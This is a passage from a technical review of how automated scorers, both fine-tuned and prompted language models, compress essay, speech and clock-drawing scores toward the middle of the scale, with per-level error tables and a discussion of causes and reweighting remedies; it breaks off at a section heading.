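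The loss at each end also depended on the writer's first language. Among essays that human raters placed in the low band, the model agreed with the raters on 66.0% of the 500 by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers, and on 48.3% of the 321 by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers. In the high band, it agreed on 51.6% of essays by Japanese speakers and 85.6% of those by German speakers. Within each band, the European group scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than the East Asian group.

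This shift adds to the pull toward the middle at one end of the scale and offsets it at the other. Strong Japanese writers lose more than strong writers overall, and weak German writers gain more than weak writers overall. The number of training essays per language does not explain the shift, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote 56 and 52 of them but their scores shifted in opposite directions. Gayed could not determine whether the model was reacting to features of writing that the rubric ignores or to real differences in quality within the broad bands.

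### The error at each half point

Grouping scores into bands doesn't show how far off each score is. In *AiAWE*, Gayed (2026) reported finer results for the same kind of model, trained on 120 of the 480 essays and tested on the other 360. The comparison included Meta's larger LLaMA-3.3-70B, trained in the same way. The training counts in the table are the totals for all 480 essays minus the test counts.

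| Human score | Training essays | Test essays | Gemma, signed error | LLaMA, signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 2.0 | 17 | 21 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 40 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 103 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| 3.5 | 17 | 68 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| 4.0 | 17 | 53 | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| 4.5 | 17 | 46 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
| 5.0 | 14 | 25 | −0.46 | −0.70 |

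Gemma and LLaMA both scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low, and the error grew steadily toward each end. LLaMA never gave a score below 2.0. The calibration slope fitted to all 360 essays was 0.78 for Gemma and 0.66 for LLaMA. Their QWKs were 0.828 and 0.777, so both would easily pass the 0.70 threshold.

The models also scored essays slightly too low, with an average error of −0.18 for Gemma and −0.17 for LLaMA. Adding a constant to every score to correct this would reduce the error on 5.0 essays to about −0.28 for Gemma and −0.53 for LLaMA, but would worsen the over-scoring of weak essays. The figures for the two lowest levels come from four essays, so they show little more than the direction of the error.

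Skew in the training scores cannot explain much of the compression at the top, because the training set was nearly balanced from 2.0 upward. Noise can explain Gemma's result, since the shrinkage formula gives a slope of about 0.81 for a model with Gemma's accuracy trained on this mix of scores, close to the observed 0.78. For LLaMA, the formula gives about 0.76, but the observed slope was 0.66, which is more compression than its accuracy alone would produce.

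### Speaking tests

The International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE) includes 4,332 recorded monologues by learners and native speakers. In *Mitigating Data Imbalance in Automated Speaking Assessment*, Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict each speaker's level on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a six-level language scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient). ICNALE's learners range from A2 to B2. A speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and the language model BERT assigned a level to the transcript.

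| | Over all recordings | Averaged over levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| Accuracy within one level | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| Root mean squared error, in levels | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The macro averages are worse on all three measures, so the scorer does worse on the less common levels. Macro accuracy is 7.3 percentage points lower, and a training loss designed for rare levels raised it only to 49.3%. We cannot tell from this gap whether the errors lean toward the middle, and the paper's tables give no recall or signed error for individual levels.

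Two features of the design made the task harder. The scorer received only a transcript, which omits most information about pronunciation and hesitation. The levels came from the learners' vocabulary size and their scores on tests such as IELTS and TOEFL, not from ratings of the recordings. A B2 speaker who gave a poor monologue is still labelled B2, which adds noise that no scorer can remove.

*An Effective Strategy for Modeling Score Ordinality and Non-uniform Intervals* (2025) describes a speaking scorer that tended to overestimate toward the middle levels, A2+ and B1, and gives the uneven mix of training labels as the likely cause.

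The speechocean762 collection provides ratings of the recordings themselves. Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, on 2,500 of its recordings and tested it on another 2,500. They compared four versions that predicted a score from 1 to 10. In all four, predictions clustered between 5 and 8, and scores of 1, 2 and 10 were rare or absent. Parikh and colleagues call this a "mid-range bias" and say it inflates the overall figures.

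The 10s are missing partly because of how the labels were made. In most versions, the human score was the average of five raters, which rounds to 10 only if at least three of them gave a 10. Lenient scoring rules hide the problem further. For pronunciation accuracy, the simplest version's weighted F1 (a measure that reflects both missed scores and wrongly given ones) was 0.25 for exact matches and 0.80 when a one-point miss counted as correct. The second rule would not penalize a scorer for giving a 9 to every response that humans scored 10.

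In a second study of the same recordings, Parikh and colleagues trained the model to explain its scores in writing. The paper reports correlation, root mean squared error and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of overall classification quality. It gives no results for each level, but its analysis of the explanations allows a rough estimate. Another language model classified the tone of each explanation as negative, neutral or positive. The tone was negative for 88.1% of the recordings that the scorer rated as poor, but for only 44.5% of those that human raters rated as poor.

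If the tone of an explanation depends only on the scorer's own rating, these percentages imply that the scorer recognised about 45% of the recordings that humans rated poor and about 88% of those they rated good. It placed about 46% of the poor recordings in the neutral group and 9% in the positive group. In a collection where most scores are near the top, the scorer therefore loses accuracy almost entirely on weak speakers. Learners with poor pronunciation also often receive an explanation that doesn't say so.

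Scorers with very high correlations should lose much less. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, trained graders on 31,476 submissions to Linguaskill, an English speaking test scored from 1 to 6. They adjusted the graders' scores with a straight line fitted to a separate set, and they report only overall metrics, not accuracy at each score level. On 1,049 submissions in general English, the correlation with human scores was 0.954 for the whole test and 0.892 for its last part.

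If the adjustment was an ordinary least-squares fit, the calibration slope is the square of the correlation, or about 0.91 for the whole test and 0.80 for the last part. A speaker two points above average would score 0.18 points too low on the whole test and 0.41 too low on the last part. The gap is smaller on the whole test because its score averages five parts, so some of the errors cancel.

### Classifiers of CEFR level

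*CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (Matsumura and Arase, 2026) reports results for every level, along with the number of training examples behind them. Its scorers predict the CEFR level of texts, including single sentences, so the labels describe how advanced a text is. The first dataset, CEFR-SP, has 13,990 English training sentences, each labelled by two annotators. The scorer in the table is BERT trained in the ordinary way. F1 balances recall and precision, where precision is the share of sentences assigned to a level that truly belong there.

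| CEFR-SP | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences, first annotator | 513 | 2,772 | 6,329 | 3,603 | 732 | 41 |
| Training sentences, second annotator | 77 | 1,718 | 5,826 | 4,727 | 1,570 | 72 |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

F1 falls sharply at A1 and C2, the lowest and highest levels. Across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, its standard deviation was 0.26 at A1 and 0.20 at C2, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 at the other levels. Some runs barely learned to recognise the two rare levels. Two other training methods raised F1 to at least 0.76 at A1 and 0.86 at C2, so unavoidable noise did not cause most of the loss.

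The number of examples does not fully explain the pattern, since A1 had more training sentences than C2 but a lower F1. The annotators disagreed strongly about A1, which the first gave to 513 sentences and the second to 77. The second therefore placed at least 436 of the first annotator's A1 sentences at a higher level. A scorer trained on both sets of labels gets contradictory information about what counts as A1.

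The second set, UniversalCEFR, shows a different pattern. It covers 13 languages. Matsumura and Arase merged its C1 and C2 levels because C2 was so rare.

| UniversalCEFR | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 1,430 | 13,962 | 15,742 | 4,891 | 3,448 |
| F1 on sentences | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Training documents | 4,851 | 7,446 | 6,702 | 3,838 | 2,700 |
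| F1 on documents | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For sentences, the two rarest levels had the highest F1. This does not rule out a pull toward the middle, because F1 doesn't measure the direction of errors and depends on the mix of levels in the test set. A1 made up 3.6% of the training sentences but 17.6% of the test sentences. The test set has relatively few A2 sentences, so few can be mislabelled as A1, which keeps A1 precision high. The lowest and highest levels also have only one neighbour to be confused with, and merging C1 with C2 removes the hardest distinction at the top.

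*Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on equal numbers of German texts at each of six levels and reports fairly even performance across them. The average error was 0.233 levels and no text was more than one level off, so about 23% of texts received the wrong level. The study did not also fine-tune the model on a skewed set, so the result does not show how much the balancing helped.

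### Essay collections with only aggregate results

Per-level results for fine-tuned scorers are hard to find for the large public essay collections. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compares real with synthetic training essays, evaluating scorers on ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' essays scored from 1.0 to 5.0. It uses mean absolute error, root mean squared error, rank correlation and QWK, which are all aggregate metrics. A scorer trained on synthetic essays could therefore do well on these metrics even if it had learned nothing about the best essays.

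Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, criticise most essay-scoring research for relying on the original ASAP collection and a single metric. They tested eight types of model on 27,000 French exam essays with two raters each, and on 961 more with at least nine raters each. They also grouped essays by whether the raters agreed or were one or two levels apart. This shows how a scorer handles essays that are hard to judge, but not how it handles those at the ends of the scale. The 961 essays would suit a per-level test, because an average of nine or more ratings contains little random error.

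Fine-tuned models have published QWKs of 0.78 to 0.80 on ASAP 2.0. If such a model predicts the conditional mean, its estimated calibration slope is between 0.64 and 0.67. It would score essays rated 6 at 4.9 to 5.0 on average, and essays rated 1 at about 1.7. A second human rater does only slightly better, averaging 5.2 and 1.5.

The estimate assumes that the scorer learned the rare levels as well as the common ones. The split used by Pu and colleagues has only 127 training essays scored 6, compared with 5,326 scored 3, so the true loss at the highest level could be larger than estimated. PERSUADE 2.0, the source of the ASAP 2.0 essays, has the same problem.

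### When the middle is hardest

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, which tested scorers on two open biology questions. One asked how carbon monoxide from smoking impairs exercise, and the other asked why a man with anaemia finds exercise difficult. A biology education expert checked each answer against ten yes/no criteria, such as whether it mentioned a change in energy production, so an answer could score from 0 to 10.

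The fine-tuned scorer was trained on answers from 669 students at 25 high schools in Israel and tested on answers from 152 other students. It consisted of 20 separate classifiers built on a Hebrew version of BERT, one for each criterion on each question. A second human expert scored the same test answers, as did general language models given instructions and a few examples. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, was given ten examples per criterion. The table gives the average number of criteria on which each scorer disagreed with the first expert.

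| Criteria met | Smoking: second expert | Smoking: fine-tuned | Smoking: GPT-4o | Anaemia: second expert | Anaemia: fine-tuned | Anaemia: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 2.17 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
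| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.43 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 2.33 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0 |

GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on more than two criteria for answers that met four to seven of them, but on less than one for answers at either end of the scale. The fine-tuned model also disagreed more on mid-range answers, though never on more than 1.5 criteria, and on the anaemia question its disagreement stayed above 1 up to the highest-scoring answers. The second expert did not disagree more on mid-range answers.

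These results are compatible with mid-range bias because they measure how much a scorer disagrees with the expert, not whether it scores too high or too low. Suppose an answer meets five of ten criteria, and a scorer misses one of those five and wrongly credits one the answer doesn't meet. It disagrees with the expert on two criteria, but its total of 5 is correct. A second scorer that gives every perfect answer a 9 disagrees on only one criterion per answer, but it scores all the best students too low. The first scorer looks worse in the table because it disagrees on more criteria, even though only the second has a systematic error.

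The fine-tuned model scored perfect anaemia answers 1.18 points too low on average, and answers that met no criteria 0.17 points too high. Errors at either end of the scale can only move a score toward the middle, so random mistakes on individual criteria could account for both figures.

The lowest and highest scores are also easier to assign in this task than in essay scoring. An answer that mentions none of the ten elements is easy to recognise, and so is one that states them all clearly, while a partly correct answer requires a separate judgement about each element. The difference between a 5 and a 6 essay is a matter of degree, and raters often disagree about it. In the biology data, the two experts' chance-corrected agreement on each criterion was between 0.89 and 0.98, so rater noise could cause little shrinkage.

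The scorers were also trained on different label distributions. An essay scorer has only a few essays with a score of 6 to learn from. Each biology classifier learned a single yes/no criterion, so any answer that met the criterion was a positive example, whatever its total score. Skew in the total scores therefore affected training only through how often students met each criterion.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* lists the direction of the errors as a topic for future work. The same data could show the direction through a table of the total score's signed error for answers that met two to eight criteria, where a scorer can err either way.

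## Do models that never saw the skewed ratings compress scores too?

Prompted models also give too many mid-range scores, both to school essays and to patients' clock drawings. These models are not fitted to human scores for the task, so they cannot have learned from skewed ratings which scores are common. Skewed training labels are therefore not the only cause of mid-range bias.

### Twenty-two models and one rubric

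Rangel and Davalos tested 22 prompted models in November 2026. They gave 18 open-weight models the official ASAP 2.0 rubric and the random sample of 1,000 essays, without any scored examples. The models came from nine families and had between 21 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The median spread ratio was 0.62, and the models' average score rose only from 2.15 on essays that humans scored 1 to 4.00 on essays that humans scored 6. The median model gave a 1 to only 8% of the 79 essays that humans scored 1.

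Larger models were not reliably better. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, had the highest QWK at 0.604, but Gemma-4-31B reached 0.578 with 31 billion, a difference within sampling error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than five times the size of V4-Flash, and both had a QWK of 0.47. Newer versions were not reliably better either. QWK fell from 0.604 for GLM-5.2 to 0.50 for GLM-5.3 and from 0.50 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.39 for MiniMax-M3, but rose from 0.43 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.49 for Kimi-K2.6.

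Combining models did not help either. GLM-5.2 alone still did better than the median score of the three best models (QWK 0.594) or of 17 models (0.535). Combining scores cancels errors that models make independently, but the models shared many of their errors. On 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human score. Humans had given 64% of those essays a 5 or 6.

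Compression accounts for only a small part of the low agreement, which arises mostly because the models rank the essays differently from the raters. The median rank correlation between model and human scores was 0.53. By the formula given earlier, that correlation and a spread ratio of 0.62 give a QWK of 0.47, close to the observed median of 0.48. Stretching the scores to the human spread would raise QWK only to about 0.53.

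A scorer with a correlation of 0.53 that minimised squared error would have a spread ratio of 0.53. The median prompted model therefore compressed scores no more than an ideal scorer with equally weak information about the essays. Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration rather than capacity limits prompted scoring, but rescaling the best model alone with 100 human-scored essays did not raise its QWK.

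They also ran four proprietary models from Anthropic, but only on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.613 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.511. The best open-weight model had 0.610 on the same essays. With so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps those of the best open-weight models.

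Rangel and Davalos report only QWK for these four models, so it is unclear whether the models also compress scores. The conditional-mean scorer from the earlier worked example also has a QWK of 0.75, yet it gives essays that deserve a 6 an average score of 4.78.

### What a fuller rubric changes

Kucia and colleagues tested how the amount of instruction affects prompted scorers. One prompt gave only the scale, from 1 (minimum) to 6 (maximum), and the other gave the full description of each level. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, their best model, on ASAP 2.0. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the other rows using the QWK formula.

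| | Scale only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of model scores (human: 1.01) | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Spread ratio | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Average signed error | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| QWK | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Calibration slope | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The rubric widened the model's scores and removed most of the harshness, but the correlation did not change, so the model ordered the essays no better than before. The spread ratio of 0.90 also shows that a prompted model need not compress scores severely, although with a slope of 0.55 the best essays still get scores well below the human ones.

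The same change did not work when the model scored several traits at once. On ELLIPSE, where raters mark six traits such as grammar and vocabulary, the full rubric narrowed the spread of Llama's scores on all six. The standard deviation for grammar fell from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the human scores. On a third collection with three traits, the spread barely changed. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

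### Clock drawings with equal numbers at every score

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, a University of Florida study, avoided the shortage of extreme cases by using a balanced set of 597 clock drawings from a US survey of people aged 65 and over. In this test for cognitive impairment, the patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate).

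They compared trained image models with four prompted ones: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The prompted models received a short description of each score and no examples. The best trained model was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. It was trained on drawings from the same survey, which has 63,351 drawings, a fifth of them held back for testing.

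GPT-5 scored 92% of drawings within one point of the clinicians' score, about the same as the trained model's 91%. But it gave the same score as the clinicians to only 35% of the drawings they scored 0 and 22% of those they scored 5. It scored 57 of the 97 zeros as 1, and 60 of the 100 fives as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of the 100 fives. GPT-5.4, the newer OpenAI model, had a larger average error than GPT-5. GPT-5's scores were also pulled toward the middle on 386 drawings from Thailand.

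The trained model made errors toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Their error patterns were more alike than this gap suggests, because GPT-5 made more errors of every kind. The published error figures imply that GPT-5 gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings and the trained model to about 42%, so errors toward the middle made up around 60% of all errors for both models. Their calibration slopes also differed only slightly, by 0.049.

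The comparison still bears on label skew. Under 1% of the survey's test drawings scored zero, so the trained model probably learned from very skewed scores. Its slope was nevertheless slightly steeper than that of GPT-5, which had no such scores to learn from.

The researchers attribute GPT-5's errors to a tendency to avoid extreme scores that it is able to give. As evidence, they note that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that clinicians scored 4, but to only 22 of those scored 5. These counts show that GPT-5 can give the top score, but also that it could not distinguish the 4s from the 5s. A cautious scorer that could distinguish them would give most of its 5s to the drawings that clinicians scored 5.

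Caution is a better supported explanation at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings scored 0 and to only two of those scored 1. It could distinguish many of the worst drawings from better ones, but its threshold for giving a 0 was too strict.

### Two attempts to remove the compression

The Florida researchers then tested two possible causes in the prompt. One was that GPT-5 had never seen what a 0 or a 5 looks like, so they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The other was that medical language made the model cautious, so they removed it and asked the model to act as an expert in image quality.

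| | GPT-5, rubric only | With 30 scored examples | Without medical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Within one point | 92% | 94% | 87% |
| Correct on drawings scored 0 | 35% | 41% | 37% |
| Correct on drawings scored 5 | 22% | 52% | 5% |

With examples, GPT-5's accuracy on 5s more than doubled. It scored only six more of the 97 drawings rated 0 correctly, which could be chance. Its average error came close to the trained model's 0.52, but it still scored nearly half of the 5s and most of the 0s wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern with examples.

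Removing the medical wording made the results worse, particularly for the 5s. This counts against the idea that clinical terms trigger caution, but the new prompt also dropped an instruction to use the survey's criteria and published definitions, and it stated the time the clock should show, which the original prompt did not. A model that checks the hands more strictly would give fewer 5s. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the medical terms from the effect of these other changes.

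### Speech models that give weak speakers high scores

Prompted models that take speech as input make errors that look different. In *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio the speechocean762 rubric and had it score all 5,000 recordings from 0 to 10, with no training on the task. Human raters gave 863 recordings an accuracy score of 6 or lower, but the model gave none of them a score that low. It also failed to give a low score to 95.7% of the recordings with poor fluency and 89.3% of those with poor prosody (rhythm and intonation).

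Qwen2-Audio's scores were extremely compressed around a high value, with nearly every recording getting between 7 and 9 whatever its quality. Its average accuracy score was 7.71 for recordings that humans scored below 7 and 8.21 for the rest. For fluency, the averages were 7.55 and 7.59. Parikh and colleagues describe this as overestimation, and *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) lists over-scoring as a repeated finding for prompted speech models, but leniency alone would keep the distance between weak and strong speakers.

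Other prompted models also tend towards certain scores, not always those in the middle. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five language models score chatbot answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and Mistral Small gave more 4s than human raters did. Reordering the rubric or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed between 16% and 52% of individual scores, but the overall distribution stayed much the same for every model except the smallest. These tendencies seem to depend more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

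All 18 open-weight models compressed scores, but they were not all harsh or all lenient. Their average error on ASAP 2.0 ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and 12 of them scored lower than the human raters on average. Average error differed even within one model family, at −0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and +0.28 for V4-Pro.

### Caution learned from human feedback

Developers train language models to produce answers that people prefer. The Florida researchers suggest that this teaches models to avoid extreme ratings, as human raters do. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest that, for speech, training for helpfulness and politeness makes models avoid low scores.

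Politeness can explain why weak speakers get high scores, but not why strong essays get low ones. It also fits badly with the harsh scores most models gave on ASAP 2.0, and with Llama-3.1-70B's grammar scores on ELLIPSE, which were about a point below the human raters' on a five-point scale. A learned tendency to avoid both ends of the scale would fit the essay and clock results better. Testing this would require scores from the same model before and after feedback training, and these studies used only finished models.

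### Expectations from pretraining

Before feedback training, a language model is trained on a huge body of text, which may contain few extreme examples. Parikh and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-Audio's training data included little badly pronounced speech. A text model's training data will include many grades, reviews and rubrics, which may make some scores more likely than others before the model processes the essay. This would act like the score proportions in a trained scorer's training data. Rangel and Davalos also could not rule out that some models were trained on ASAP 2.0, which is public.

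Evidence from other tasks makes it plausible that models compress scores even if they never saw the skewed ratings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models still lean strongly toward "yes" or "no" on logic questions, depending on the model. Researchers have estimated such leanings since 2021 by giving a model an input with no content, and the same method would work for essays. If a model given the rubric and a neutral placeholder instead of an essay put most of its probability on a 3, that would be evidence that it leans toward that score before seeing any essay. A placeholder would be a better input than a blank essay, because a blank essay really does deserve a 1.

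The Florida researchers doubt that imbalance in pretraining is the whole explanation, partly because GPT-5 compressed scores on a balanced test set. This is weak evidence because balancing the test set changes the mix of drawings but not any bias the model learned in pretraining. Their better argument is that the compression remained even with examples from every score.

### Weak anchoring to the scale

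A rubric may say that a 6 shows "clear and consistent mastery" without conveying how good a 15-year-old's essay has to be to earn one. This explanation, which Rangel and Davalos favour, has the most direct support, because researchers have changed the anchors and the scores have moved. Giving Llama the full rubric widened the spread of its scores on ASAP 2.0, and giving GPT-5 scored drawings helped it with the 5s.

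Scores also depend on the score range in the prompt. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to rate the toxicity of sentences. When ratings were converted to a scale from 1 to 7, changing only the rating scale in the prompt moved a model's average error by as much as 0.93 points. Ratings given on a scale from −3 to 3 were too high by 0.31 on average, probably because the models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Longer prompts with scored examples reduced the problem.

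Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MADRAG*, tested anchoring on essays. For each new essay and each trait, such as organization, their system retrieves the most similar scored essay at every score level and shows these to the model. They also tried having one copy of the model argue for the essay and another against it before a third gave the score. The table covers 2,474 cases, all from one set of essays, in which at least one human rater gave a trait the lowest or highest possible score.

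| | Within one point, no examples | Within one point, with examples | Average error, no examples | Average error, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model scores all traits | 47.7% | 56.6% | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| Separate model for each trait | 42.4% | 75.3% | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Separate model for each trait, after a debate | 57.5% | 79.5% | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Retrieved examples helped in every arrangement, and most when the model scored one trait at a time. Debate without examples helped much less. On a second set with only 67 such cases, examples again raised the rate of agreement within one point from 75.9% to 85.5% for separate models without debate.

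These figures overstate the remaining bias. A case counts even if only one rater gave the extreme score, so a second human would also miss some of them. The figures also combine the lowest and highest scores, so they don't show whether the examples spread the scores out or only corrected harshness. The full system did score harshly. When Keramati and colleagues examined 173 of its large errors on traits where the human raters roughly agreed, 146 of the scores were too low.

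An example may do more than show what a score means. Li and colleagues found that a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4 pulled several models toward that score. Five examples at each level, as in the clock test, show the model what each score looks like, but also suggest that all scores are equally common. Either could cause an improvement, so these experiments don't fully separate weak anchoring from prior expectations. Comparing skewed and equal proportions of examples, while keeping the total number the same, would do so.

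Models need less help when the differences are obvious. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate how positive or negative sentences were. Another model had written the sentences to cover the whole range. Agreement with the average of ten human ratings was about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Agreement that high allows only modest compression, as the earlier account of shrinkage predicts.

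### Inattention to essay length

Human scores on ASAP 2.0 rise steeply with essay length (rank correlation 0.73). For the models that Rangel and Davalos tested, the median correlation between score and length is 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

Any compressed scorer would produce that pattern, because long essays mostly have high scores. Two other results are stronger evidence that length carried information the models did not use. After controlling for the median model score, length still had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The models also agreed least with humans on the essay questions where human scores followed length much more closely than the models' scores did. Over seven questions, agreement tended to be lower where that gap was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.86. A model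 that ignores part of what raters reward will miss some of the differences between essays, so its scores will vary less.

Giving length less weight than human raters do cannot be a general cause of compression. GPT-5 also compressed its scores for clock drawings, which have no length. On ELLIPSE, Llama-3.1-70B's scores correlated with length at 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the human raters' scores, yet the model's scores were narrower on all six traits. It is also unclear whether a scorer should copy the raters' use of length, since Kucia and colleagues suggest that raters confuse length with quality and that the model keeps closer to the rubric.

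### How much label skew explains

In the earlier worked example, the skew in the training scores caused 0.71 of the 1.22-point shortfall on essays that deserve a 6, and 0.27 of the 0.78-point excess on essays that deserve a 1. Skew can therefore explain more than half of the bias at a very rare score and about a third at a less rare one, if the scorer has learned everything else correctly.

Skewed training ratings cannot explain why prompted models compress scores more than fine-tuned ones. Prompted models average 4.00 on essays scored 6, compared with an estimated 4.9 to 5.0 for models fine-tuned on ASAP 2.0, and 2.15 on essays scored 1, compared with about 1.7. Training on skewed ratings thus seems to reduce compression, because what models learn from the ratings helps more than the skew hurts. Balancing the training scores could undo the harm from the skew in a trained scorer, but not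 in a prompted model, which has no training scores.

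## Can different training restore the extremes?

Different training can move a scorer's predictions toward the extremes, but it usually makes the scorer somewhat less accurate on ordinary work. Developers can change the training objective so that rare scores count for more, or change the training examples by copying, collecting or inventing work at the rare levels. Few studies of either approach report how it affected scores for the best and worst work.

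### Weighting errors on rare scores

The oldest remedy multiplies each essay's error by a weight that is larger for rarer scores. With inverse-frequency weights, the ten essays scored 6 in the ASAP 2.0 sample count as much in total as the 372 essays scored 3. One wrongly marked 6 can then distort what the model learns about that score, so developers often make the weights less unequal by taking their square roots.

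Label distribution smoothing, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, softens them differently. It first averages each score's count with its neighbours', as described earlier, and weights by the inverse of the result, so a rare score with common neighbours gets less extra weight than its own count suggests. If the smoothed count is again half a score's own count plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the weights, relative to an essay scored 3, are:

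| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse frequency | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 37.2 |
| Square root of inverse frequency | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Inverse of smoothed frequency | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 14.9 |

With plenty of data, inverse-frequency weights have the same effect as training on equal numbers of essays at every score level. In the earlier worked example, that removed more than half of the shortfall on 6s but made scores for ordinary essays less accurate on average. Real scorers may gain less, because a large network can fit every training essay almost exactly, and weighting errors that are already close to zero changes little.

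Yang and colleagues tested the weights on one set of human ratings, in which several people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. They trained an older type of text network on 5,200 pairs and tested it on 1,000 pairs spread evenly over the scale. The table gives the mean squared error for scores grouped by how many training pairs fell in the same 0.1-point interval.

| Training method | All | Over 100 pairs | 20 to 100 pairs | Under 20 pairs |
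|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.974 | 0.851 | 1.520 | 0.984 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 1.005 | 0.894 | 1.482 | 1.046 |
| Smoothed weights | 0.914 | 0.819 | 1.319 | 0.955 |
| Smoothed weights and features | 0.907 | 0.802 | 1.363 | 0.942 |

Plain inverse weights made the model worse, even on the rarest scores. Smoothed weights reduced the error in every group, by 13% in the middle group but only 3% in the rarest. The last row adds feature smoothing, which adjusts the network's internal features so that their averages and spreads change gradually from one score to the next. This method added little here, although it is aimed at scarcity, which caused the network to treat children's faces like those of 30-year-olds. Scores were grouped by how common they were, not by their position on the scale, so the results do not show how the error changed at either end.

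A speaking test shows the trade-off more clearly. In *An Effective Automated Speaking Assessment Approach to Mitigating Data Scarcity*, Lo, Chao and colleagues (2024) trained scorers on ICNALE, a collection of monologues by Asian learners of English. For a scorer that used wav2vec 2.0, a network that works directly on the sound, inverse-frequency weights lowered overall accuracy from 79.7% to 75.6%, or nine fewer correct recordings out of 217, but raised macro-averaged accuracy from 72.7% to 75.1%. For a second scorer, which read transcripts, softer weights raised overall accuracy from 57.6% to 62.7% and left the macro average at 55.5%.

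### Balanced MSE

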